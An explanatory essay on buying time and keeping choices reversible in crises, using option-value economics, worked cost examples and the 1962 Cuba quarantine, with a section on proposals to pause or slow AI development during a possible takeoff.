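# Buying time and preserving reversibility in a crisis

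## What it means to buy time in a crisis

On 20 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy met his National Security Council to choose between bombing the Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba and blockading the island. He decided to start with the blockade. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), he expected to know within a day or two of starting it whether work on the missiles had stopped, which would leave Washington "in a better position to know what move to make next".

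Buying time in a crisis means choosing a step because it keeps later choices open, whether or not it helps end the crisis. A blockade alone would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but Kennedy could later lift it, tighten it or follow it with an air strike. An air strike, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected to kill several thousand Russians, would have been irreversible. Leaders facing bank runs, market crashes and epidemics have taken similar steps to buy time. But a crisis can get worse while everyone waits, sometimes faster than anyone learns anything useful.

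### The basic terms

A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop or restriction meant to gain time before a larger decision. A car plant that stands idle because its supplier went bankrupt is not paused in this sense, because nobody chose to stop it. The activity being stopped may belong to someone else. In 1962, for example, the Americans set out to stop Soviet cargo so that they could postpone an American decision. In many pauses, one party carries the burden while another gains the time.

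A reversible step is one that a leader can later undo with little difficulty or harm relative to the stakes, while the other main choices remain available. This definition is loose because no step is strictly reversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves on. In practice, leaders need to consider both how hard or harmful it would be to undo a step and which choices would remain afterward, and people tend to forget the second part. Kennedy could have ended the blockade of Cuba in an afternoon, but if Soviet crews had hidden the missiles by then, he could no longer have ordered the air strike he had put off.

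Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information, rather than having to decide now. In their dictionary entry *Option value*, the economists Black, Hashimzade and Myles (2012) use the example of an investor. An investor who puts money into a project today can't recover it if the market worsens, while one who waits a year can invest if the market improves and walk away if it doesn't. The option value is the expected result of deciding later minus the expected result of deciding now. Waiting has option value only if new information could change the decision. If Kennedy had meant to bomb the sites whatever the next photographs showed, waiting for them would have had no option value, though it might still have given his generals time to prepare.

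Economists also use the phrase "option value" in other ways. *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces one of them to B. A. Weisbrod's 1964 work, where it means the fee people would pay to keep a public park available even though they will probably never visit it. That sense depends on people disliking risk, whereas even someone indifferent to risk benefits from deciding after the facts are in, as long as waiting does little enough harm.

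Buying time often has a significant downside, usually because an option disappears or becomes harder to carry out during the wait. Black and colleagues note that option value can be negative, for instance if competitors may enter the market first. In the Cuban missile crisis, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them too well for anyone to find. Kennedy accepted that the threat grew daily. Intelligence analysts estimated that about fifty missiles would be working by mid-December if the United States blockaded the island and left the sites alone. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen replied that the build-up would end if, as everyone seemed to agree, the Russians would not force their way through a blockade. This was a fair answer about missiles still at sea,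 but it didn't address Taylor's point about those already in Cuba.

A trigger is the event or measurement that starts a pause. In October 1962 it was a set of aerial photographs of missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow that September against placing offensive missiles there, but he had left open what he would do if they appeared. Spy planes flew no photographic missions over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because the Americans did not want to provoke the new air defences, so construction continued for weeks before they had the evidence that would have prompted a response. Leaders can go further and set a rule in advance that fixes both the trigger and the response. The book chapter *Second-Order Decisions* (2023) treats rules, delegation and small steps as strategies that people choose before they face the decision itself,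 and sorts them by when they require effort. Setting a trigger before a crisis takes a lot of argument, but should leave little to argue about when the crisis comes.

An exit condition is the event, date or finding that ends a pause. Kennedy's advisers had dates in mind. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon spoke of an air strike seventy-two hours after the blockade began if Moscow did not respond, and CIA Director John McCone wanted to announce that deadline to the Russians. McNamara thought an ultimatum too risky. Kennedy's own remark about knowing "by Monday or Tuesday" points to a finding about whether work at the sites had stopped. If it had continued, he would still have had to decide what to do.

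### What a pause is not

Doing nothing also leaves choices open, at least in theory. Two days after the October meeting, Kennedy heard a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and said it contained the best argument for taking no action (National Security Council, 1962, minutes for 22 October). Inaction would have spared him a confrontation at sea and the Soviet reprisal he feared, possibly a blockade of Berlin, but it would also have let more missiles reach Cuba. A pause, by contrast, interferes with whatever is making the situation worse, so it has drawbacks from the first day. If nothing is getting worse, a leader may do better to think without imposing a pause.

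Putting off a decision out of reluctance is harder to distinguish from buying time, because the two can look exactly the same from outside. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Wait and See Is Smart Strategy* asks executives who held back investments amid the uncertainty over US tariffs whether they are "wisely waiting or merely drifting". The delay alone doesn't show which, so it helps to ask what the person expects to learn, by when, and what work is going on in the meantime. A leader who cannot say what would be different next week is probably drifting, however serious they sound. Kennedy had answers to these questions. He expected news of the missile sites within days, he wanted plans for a strike on them ready in three days, and marines were already moving quietly into the US base at Guantanamo. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked to delay even the blockade until Monday, to leave time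 to consult allies.

The third kind of action easily mistaken for buying time is the half-measure, a limited action meant to settle the matter. Kennedy said that if it came to an air strike, he would hit only the missiles and their sites and leave the Soviet bombers in Cuba alone. This was a much smaller operation than the 800 sorties the Joint Chiefs had planned, but it would have left him few options. McNamara warned that even the larger strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the rest could still be fired. The size of a step is therefore a poor guide to whether it buys time, since a modest attack may commit a government further than a blockade that ties up much of its navy.

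The same measure can be a pause in one adviser's plan and part of a settlement in another's. McNamara wanted the blockade to open a negotiation that might end with the United States having to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, wanted a short wait and then an air strike if the Soviets kept building. Taylor objected that a blockade would not end the missile threat. This is a strong objection to the blockade as a solution but a weak one if it is only a pause, since a pause leaves the solution for later. His other objection, that the consequences of using force would be much worse after a delay, applies in both cases, and anyone proposing a pause has to answer it.

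### Four cases and five tasks

Four historical pauses supply most of the evidence on how this works.

The first is the blockade itself, which Washington called a "quarantine", Rusk's preferred word. From 24 October to 20 November 1962, the US Navy barred shipments of offensive weapons to Cuba, postponing the decision whether to bomb the missile sites or invade.

In early 1933, as depositors across the United States withdrew their savings, state governors and then President Franklin D. Roosevelt declared bank holidays, which closed the banks. The national closure postponed the decision about which banks were sound enough to reopen, and the first banks reopened after a week.

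Stock market circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a steep fall in prices, often for fifteen minutes and in the worst case for the rest of the day. They postpone thousands of decisions about whether to sell and at what price.

From early 2020, governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by closing schools and workplaces and ordering people to stay at home. These measures lasted weeks at first, but many places reimposed them repeatedly over more than a year. The larger decision was how to live with the virus in the long run, and how much illness and restriction to accept.

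These cases differ in almost everything except their structure. The shortest lasts minutes. Kennedy faced an opponent who could bargain, while no health minister could negotiate with a virus. Still, whoever orders a pause has the same five tasks:

1. Judge the cost. The pause has to be worth more than it takes from the people who bear it, including whatever the closing window removes.
2. Check that the step is reversible, and that the other main choices will survive it. The quarantine of Cuba is the main case.
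3. Use the time. The bank holidays show what officials can get done behind closed doors, and how quickly they have to do it.
4. Set the trigger. Circuit breakers are the purest example, since an exchange publishes the number years before anyone needs it.
5. End the pause. Lockdowns were costly enough, and long enough, to make the exit at least as hard as the entry.

The tasks should be done in a different order from the one above. Weighing the downsides of a pause comes first, because they can rule it out altogether. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. As with insurance, the premium can be more than the protection is worth. A trigger is most useful when it is set before the crisis, and an exit condition is easiest to agree on before people get used to the pause or tired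 of it.

### Why people ask about pauses in an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems act as extra researchers and help produce better systems, which then add to the research workforce again. It calls this an "intelligence explosion" when the loop compresses years of advances into months or less. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" for a related threshold, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this threshold has not been reached and is not inevitable.

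The early part of the loop is already visible. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. It is less clear whether this leads to an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. By one calculation in the paper, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that no other bottleneck appears and that research effort keeps yielding progress at rates estimated from limited past data.

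Forecasters also disagree about how AI progress will accelerate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts a rapid takeoff, over months or weeks, with a gradual one in which progress speeds up dramatically but continuously. It also separates takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which they change the economy. The second distinction may matter more for decisions about pauses, because the acceleration could happen inside a few laboratories before outsiders see much of it. The gap in the flights over Cuba caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

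Buying time matters because of how fast events could move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which a takeoff lasts 18 months, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI reaches the halfway mark on Gan's capability index only after about 15 months, so a government that waited until then to act would have about three months left. The scenario is not a forecast, but any process that feeds on itself tends to leave people the least time near the end, when they most want it.

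Many of the people building the systems share the worry. In July 2026, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to "the option to buy time" and does not demand a slowdown now. The signatories were asking for something close to the textbook definition of option value. They said they could not create the option themselves because any company or country that slowed down alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reported that no single lab could risk slowing down by itself.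 In June, Anthropic had already called for a similar option so that society and safety research could keep up, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

The word "pause" is in dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to steer safely. In a passage of the same essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security around its weights (the learned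 numbers that anyone with a copy can run). By the definition above, this delay is a partial pause, meaning a pause that binds only some of the places or parties that matter.

Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating an international slowdown with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about what the time is for. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Anthropic's six weeks are for work the company can do on its own. Lifland expects safety to need many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so thinks a pause must first be used to secure a deal.

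## Deciding whether a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile if the benefit of the better decision it makes possible exceeds the harm caused by waiting. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to compare the two for decisions about forests and farmland. Much of their reasoning applies to a crisis, but they could usually treat waiting as the easy choice, which a leader facing a bank run or an epidemic can't do.

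### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how to decide what to do with land when some uses are permanent and its future value is uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the simplest version of the problem. A planner chooses whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, once now and again in a second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops now has no second choice to make. The planner doesn't yet know the later benefits of either use, but will know them before making the second choice.

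One way to compare options is to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and pick the option with the larger total. Fisher remarks that this may seem irrational, but admits having done it, as have generations of other cost-benefit analysts. Suppose that developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and preserved land either 0 or 16 with equal probability. Preserved land is worth 8 on average, so development looks better. But a planner who preserves the land now can still develop it later if preservation turns out to be worth 0. Waiting therefore yields either 10 or 16, an average of 13. This is 3 more than developing now yields in the second period, so the planner should develop now only if doing so brings in more than 3 extra during the first period.

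In symbols, let P and D be the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The extra 3 is then

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The option value of delaying a choice until more facts are known can't be negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Environmental economists often call this "quasi-option value".

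Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a matching result the same year while studying a ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the idea to firms, which can often delay an irreversible investment while they wait for better, though never complete, information. An earlier paper, Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), uses a small example to show how much difference waiting can make. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.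 The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it can expect income worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300, so by the usual textbook test it should go ahead. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a 50% chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650, a profit of $850. The average profit from waiting is therefore $425, which is worth $386 today. That is $86 more than the profit from building now, even though the firm loses a year's sales. The advantage comes entirely from the half of cases in which the price falls and the firm has not built. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would then matter more than the risk of building just before the price falls.

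Fisher showed that the builder's gain from postponing and the land planner's quasi-option value are formally the same quantity, which can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) ran simulations and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm did best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs.

Applying that figure to an emergency would be a mistake. Pindyck notes that the case for waiting weakens as the time available shrinks and as delay causes greater losses. A firm deciding whether to build a factory loses some income while it waits, but its situation otherwise stays the same. A pause in a crisis usually does more harm, so the calculation needs to include that harm.

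### The rule and a worked example

With that entry included, a pause is worthwhile if the expected cost of the best choice made after learning more, plus the cost of the pause, is less than the expected cost of the best choice made now. An expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a government faces a threat that is serious with probability 0.5 and otherwise harmless. Drastic action removes the threat but causes a loss of 60 in either case. Doing nothing causes a loss of 100 if the threat is serious and no loss if it is harmless. The unit could be lives or billions of dollars, as long as it is the same throughout.

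If the government decides now, acting costs 60. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it is the better choice.

Now suppose that a pause costing 5 would reveal whether the threat is serious. If it is serious, the government acts, at a cost of 60. If it is harmless, the government does nothing, at no cost. The expected cost of the later decision is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, and the pause brings the total to 35, which is 15 less than the expected cost of deciding now.

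Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, offers another way to reach the same answer that is easier to use in a meeting. Committing now makes sense only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Here the commitment is to leave the threat alone. It has a 0.5 chance of being a mistake, which would cost 40 (100 instead of 60). The product is 20, four times the 5 that the pause costs.

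The 20 is also the most that this pause could cost and still break even. If it costs 5 a week, the answer has to arrive in less than four weeks. After three weeks without an answer, 15 has gone whatever leaders do next, and one more week for 5 looks worthwhile again, provided the answer really is a week away. Leaders who redo the calculation as they go can keep extending the pause this way indefinitely. Before believing a new estimate of the arrival date, it helps to ask why the previous ones were wrong. Economists have also applied option models to lockdowns, where the running cost is high enough for this problem to matter in practice.

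It also matters who bears the cost of 5. The rule adds everyone's costs together, so a pause can pass while ruining people who gain nothing from the better decision. A government may be able to compensate them, and if so, the compensation is a fair test of whether it estimated the cost of the pause honestly.

### When delay raises the price of acting

So far, the example has favored pausing by assuming that drastic action costs the same after the pause as before it. Suppose instead that the window for action is closing, and waiting raises the cost of action from 60 to 80. The government still acts if it learns that the threat is serious, because 80 is less than 100. The expected cost of the later decision is now 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, and adding 5 for the pause makes the total 45. The gain from pausing falls from 15 to 5.

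If acting after the pause costs 90, pausing has no advantage. The later decision costs 0.5 × 90 = 45, and adding 5 for the pause gives 50, the same as deciding now. Above 90, the government should not pause, even though it would learn the exact truth, because acting on it later would cost too much.

### When the answer may be wrong

Information in a crisis is rarely perfect. Suppose instead that the pause produces a signal of "serious" or "harmless" that is right 75% of the time, whichever is true, and that action still costs 60.

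Both signals are equally likely because the threat is equally likely to be serious or harmless. A "serious" signal raises the probability that the threat is serious from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected cost of doing nothing is then 0.75 × 100 = 75, so the government acts, which costs 60. A "harmless" signal lowers the probability to 0.25. The expected cost of doing nothing is then 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the government does nothing. The expected cost of deciding after the signal is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 25 = 42.5. Adding 5 for the pause brings the total to 47.5.

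The pause is still worthwhile, but the gain is now only 2.5. At 70% accuracy there would be no gain. Officials who promise "better information" within a week should therefore say how much better, because a signal can sound reliable and still not justify a modest delay.

The two problems together are worse than either alone. If the government has the 75% signal but the cost of acting rises to 80, it does nothing whichever signal it gets. Doing nothing costs 75 after a "serious" signal and 25 after a "harmless" one, so the later decision costs 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 25 = 50, and the pause brings the total to 55. Pausing is now worse than deciding at once by 5, the cost of the pause. The signal still carries information about the threat, but neither result would change what the government does.

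With the weaker signal, the gain from pausing disappears if the cost of action rises from just 60 to 65, whereas with a perfect answer the cost could rise to 90. A leader who expects both rough information and a rising cost of action should be much more wary of a pause than either problem alone would suggest.

### A pause that teaches nothing

If the pause reveals nothing, the government faces the same choice afterward as before, and the total is 50 + 5 = 55. Such a pause has no option value. As Bernanke notes, uncertainty that won't shrink soon should not affect the decision. If the uncertainty will be just as great next month, that is a reason for the government to decide now, on whatever grounds it has. This is easy to forget in a crisis, when the amount of uncertainty feels like a reason to wait.

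A pause can still be worthwhile if the government uses the time to prepare. If preparation cuts the cost of drastic action from 60 to 40, acting after the pause costs 40 + 5 = 45, which is less than 50 even if nobody learns anything. That gain comes from preparation, and the pause has to be justified on that basis. If the government both prepares and learns the truth, the total falls to 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 25. A leader should be clear about which benefit the pause is for, because learning requires investigators and preparation requires engineers or soldiers.

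Information also has to keep arriving during the pause. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original result concerned what they call independent learning, in which news about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes people learn only by going ahead. If a regulator halts a new medical treatment after a few alarming reports, there will be no new patients whose outcomes could show whether the reports were right. In such cases, continuing on a small scale, under close watch, may teach more than stopping completely, and the case for stopping has to rest on the harm it prevents.

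### When acting and waiting are both irreversible

In the land example only development is irreversible, but real choices seldom have irreversible consequences on just one side. In a later paper, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility that favour opposite decisions. A power company that installs equipment to clean its chimney gases can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years even if emissions fall sharply, which is a reason to act early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise warns in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. It gives fishing fleets as an example of an investment that can't easily be put to another use.

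Pindyck argues that if the damage is irreversible and the remedy isn't, a government should worry most about the damage proving worse than expected. It can relax a limit that turns out to be too strict, but it can't quickly undo the harm from one that was too loose. If the remedy is irreversible and the damage isn't, the government should worry most about the damage proving milder than expected, because it may find that it has paid for protection it didn't need. When both are irreversible, the answer depends on the size of each irreversibility and how soon the uncertainty will be resolved. Pindyck offers no general formula for this and doubts that one exists.

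Suppose that, in the worked example, drastic action still costs 60 after the pause but may have become impossible by then. If the threat is serious and the action is no longer available, the government suffers the full 100. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the option is below 75%, since 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90, the break-even cost found earlier.

That tolerance is high because the loss of 100 isn't much larger than the 60 it costs to prevent it. If a serious threat would instead cost 1,000, acting immediately for 60 is better than doing nothing, which has an expected cost of 500. A pause that reveals the truth and leaves the action available still costs only 35 in total, so its advantage over the best immediate choice is larger than before. But each percentage point of risk that the action becomes impossible adds 4.7 to the total, so a risk of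 a little over 5% eliminates that advantage.

The threat of catastrophe strengthens the case for finding out more, but it also makes any delay that might forfeit the remedy much harder to defend. In his "last chance" argument about the missiles in Cuba, General Taylor claimed that the risk of forfeiting the remedy was high. People on either side who invoke catastrophe tend to mention only the effect that supports their position.

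International law contains a version of the case for early action. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote the Rio Declaration, under which governments facing serious and irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the idea that uncertainty favours waiting, because both acting early and waiting can preserve future choices. Leaving the land alone does so in Arrow and Fisher's example, but a government has to intervene to keep its choices open when an epidemic is spreading or a pollutant is accumulating.

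### When better information favours commitment

It seems that people who expect better information should keep more options open. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein 1980) proves this for an all-or-nothing choice between a step that settles the future and one that leaves it open. If the flexible step is best when poor information is on the way, it remains best when the coming information improves. In the paper's example of a planner who can pave over any amount of farmland for highways, it also makes sense to pave less land now the more the planner expects to learn.

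For other choices of degree, the prospect of better information can favor keeping either more or fewer options open. In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn something about investment returns before the next decision. Saving keeps options open. The prospect of better information is a reason to save more, because the person will be able to invest more wisely, but also a reason to save less, because any given amount of savings will go further. Which effect is stronger depends on how risk-averse the person is. In Epstein's model, the more risk-averse savers save less when they expect better information.

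Another example is a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects better information later will order fewer machines and rely on hiring. If they can't, it may order more machines, and so commit itself further, because it can adjust its workforce to the price later.

A health ministry could face the same problem. If it expects to know next month which cities an epidemic will hit, it may be sensible to keep fewer ventilators in reserve today, because it will be able to send each one to the right place. Epstein's exceptions probably matter less for the largest crisis decisions, which are often close to all-or-nothing, than for questions such as how much to stockpile or how strict to make a restriction. Economists also disagree about how common the exceptions are. *The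 irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* presents results suggesting that the original effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

### Deciding without reliable numbers

All the figures in the worked example are invented, and a leader in a crisis would have to invent most of theirs too. Even long study may not help much. In 2006 Pindyck cited official projections of warming by the end of the century ranging from 1.4 to 5.8 °C, and said the economic effects were even harder to predict. A leader with only a few days to study a new threat will not produce better estimates.

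Deciding whether to pause often doesn't require an exact probability. If the other numbers from the example stay the same (a pause costs 5, immediate action costs 60 and the possible loss is 100), one can work out how likely the threat would have to be for a pause to make sense.

| What the pause provides | Cost of action afterward | Pause if the chance of a serious threat is |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 60 | between 12.5% and about 92% |
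| The truth | 80 | between 25% and about 69% |
| A signal that is right 75% of the time | 60 | between about 44% and 73% |
| A signal that is right 75% of the time | 80 | never in the right range |

The government should do nothing if the probability of danger is below the range in a given row, and act at once if it is above. The range in the top row is so wide that advisers can disagree badly about the probability and still agree to pause. Without the option to pause, someone who puts the danger at 20% would do nothing and someone who puts it at 80% would act today, but both should prefer to spend 5 to find out. Once delay raises the cost of action to 80, neither should want to pause, and their disagreement about the threat matters again. Asking advisers what probability would change their recommendation is therefore often more useful than making them agree on a figure.

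Sometimes a leader can't even guess the costs, but can still start by checking for conditions that would rule out a pause. In a teaching overview of the subject, the economist Jinhua Zhao lists four conditions that make waiting valuable: the payoff is uncertain, delay brings learning, delay is possible, and the commitment is irreversible or costly to reverse. If any of these is missing, the argument from option value fails, and supporters of the pause need a different one. The condition about learning deserves the most suspicion, because hardly anyone in a crisis will admit that they expect to learn nothing. One way to test it is to have advisers write down the decision that each possible finding would lead to. If every finding leads to the same decision, the advisers have already made up their minds.

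Whether to pause also depends on what a leader could still do afterward. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits with similarly low harms. The post distinguishes a gradual decline in the benefits from the loss of a window of opportunity, after which nothing like the original action is possible. A leader can weigh a gradual decline against what they might learn during the pause, but needs a firm deadline if the window could close. If nobody can say when it will close, it is safer to assume that it will close early, at least where the possible loss is many times the harm from acting.

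Bernanke's rule works reasonably well without numbers. It requires judging how likely we are to regret today's decision by Friday, how bad that mistake would be, and what we would lose by waiting until Friday. People who can't quantify any of these can often still tell whether the risk of deciding today is much larger or much smaller than the loss from waiting. If they can't, the gain or loss from pausing may well be small, unless one side includes a catastrophe. In that case, a small error in a guessed probability can outweigh everything else in the comparison.

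## Telling reversible steps from irreversible ones: the 1962 quarantine of Cuba

The quarantine of Cuba is a good case for learning to judge whether a step is reversible. Kennedy taped many of his meetings and an aide took minutes of others, so the arguments survive in detail. Soviet records and witnesses have since shown where the Americans were mistaken.

### The week before the decision

Kennedy first bought time by keeping the discovery of the missiles secret. When he saw the photographs on 16 October, he and nearly all his advisers leaned toward an air strike, as the political scientist Alexander George recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*. Kennedy went on with his public schedule and let his advisers argue for most of a week. He later doubted that he would have chosen as prudently if he had needed to act in the first twenty-four hours. He could have ended the secrecy at any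 moment, and its only major drawback was that Soviet crews kept building the missile sites.

*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, by Naftali and Zelikow, transcribes the tape of the crisis's first evening. McNamara told Kennedy that he needed to make no decision until 24 hours before a strike "except the decision to be prepared". He then asked what would follow even a small attack of 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft). "How do we stop at that point?" he said, and admitted that he didn't know. Asking how to stop after a step is a practical way to recognize whether it is irreversible. The planes could return to base, but what Washington had to do next would largely depend on the Soviet response.

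McNamara thought that starting with diplomacy would also be hard to reverse, even though a message would hurt nobody. He believed that approaching Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, "almost stops subsequent military action". If Kennedy did so, the missile crews could finish their work during the talks, and by then an attack would be too dangerous.

After Kennedy left the room, McNamara outlined another course. The navy would search ships bound for Cuba and remove offensive weapons, planes would watch the island constantly, and the United States would threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear strike if anyone prepared to launch the missiles. He conceded that this did not seem very acceptable, but told the others to wait until they had worked on the alternatives. Two days later, George reports, McNamara was arguing that a blockade would "maintain the options".

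### The argument on 20 October

According to the National Security Council minutes, the meeting at which Kennedy chose the blockade opened with a report that sixteen medium-range missiles were already operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after a decision to do so. The estimate of about fifty by mid-December therefore described how an existing threat would grow. George, who relied on early accounts by participants, describes Kennedy as acting before the missiles became operational, but these sixteen already were.

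McNamara thought the disadvantages of a blockade were that it would take a long time to get rid of the missiles, would cause serious political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weaker in the world. Its advantages were that it would cause the least trouble with allies and would avoid a surprise attack, which he considered contrary to American tradition. He also thought that it was the only military course compatible with leading the free world, and that it would avoid a sudden blow that might provoke a Soviet response and escalate to general war.

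Much of this is about reputation, and only the last advantage concerns the danger of starting something nobody could stop. McNamara left an obvious disadvantage off his list, and Kennedy himself had to point out that the Soviets would finish more missiles while the navy patrolled.

Taylor's argument that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles depended on their being easy to find that week. The Joint Chiefs wanted to strike on Tuesday, 23 October. Rusk asked whether they dared attack missiles that were ready to fire, and Taylor answered that leaving them in place was the greater risk. But if McNamara was right that the Chiefs' 800 sorties would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, five or six of the sixteen operational ones would survive.

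The next day, General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, gave Kennedy a much higher figure of 90 to 95%, as Morgan notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023). The difference between the two estimates didn't affect the decision. On 22 October, Kennedy told the National Security Council that a strike could not get every missile, that there might be others still undiscovered, and that some might be ready to fire with nuclear warheads. The strike Taylor called the last chance might have destroyed most of the missiles, but it would have left the rest with crews who had just come under attack.

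Robert Kennedy argued that blockading first, and bombing only after a warning, would avoid comparison with Japan's 1941 surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, doubted that anyone could combine the limited force of a blockade with an air strike.

The president chose the blockade and the preparations for a strike, but not the 72-hour deadline that Dillon and McCone had suggested. He counted on early news from the missile sites to guide his next move, and the chance to learn such news is what gives waiting its option value. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) reports that the blockade won a straw vote that day, 11 to 6.

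### How Kennedy kept his choices open

Kennedy had the air force and army prepare for harsher steps, an air strike and an invasion, while the navy carried out the milder quarantine. By 23 October, McNamara had aircraft on alert to attack the known missile sites, and invasion preparations were going ahead at full speed, according to the National Security Council (1962) minutes for that day. Without these preparations, if the quarantine had failed, Kennedy would have had to wait again while the forces got ready.

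Even preparation could commit Kennedy. Troops were to land seven days after the first air strike, and on 21 October he asked to shorten that interval. McNamara warned that this would require some irreversible actions immediately, and promised him a breakdown of the decisions involved, according to the National Security Council minutes.

Kennedy also left fuel off the list of forbidden cargo. Under Secretary of State George Ball wanted to block fuel shipments from the start. Rusk objected that this would blur the line between removing the missiles and bringing down Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. Kennedy preferred to wait, possibly for as long as a week. The navy would stop only offensive weapons at first, and he could add other arms or fuel later, which left him a harsher step short of bombing. On 26 October, as work at the missile sites continued, he had officials prepare to add petroleum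 to the list.

Rusk liked the word "quarantine" because it avoided comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Kennedy agreed to it and remarked that he could still impose a total blockade later. Dixit and colleagues say that the word also got around a legal requirement to declare war, but according to the minutes for 21 October, "quarantine" and "blockade" had the same legal meaning and the reasons for preferring "quarantine" were political.

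Officials were just as careful about what they said in public. Kennedy kept the phrase "whatever steps are necessary" in his speech so that the speech would not keep him from going further. Rusk told his colleagues to say nothing that might limit their options. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked them not to mention that an air strike would miss some of the missiles, because they might still want to order one.

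Kennedy then divided the quarantine into smaller steps. He announced it on Monday, 22 October, proclaimed it on Tuesday after the Organization of American States had approved it, and brought it into force on Wednesday. George reports that late on Tuesday Kennedy ordered the interception line moved from 800 miles to 500 miles from Cuba, after the British ambassador suggested giving the Soviets more time to think. The navy had wanted the greater distance to protect its ships from fighters based on the island, so the change would expose its sailors to some extra risk to gain a few hours' delay. However, another scholar, Graham Allison, suggested that the navy never carried out the order.

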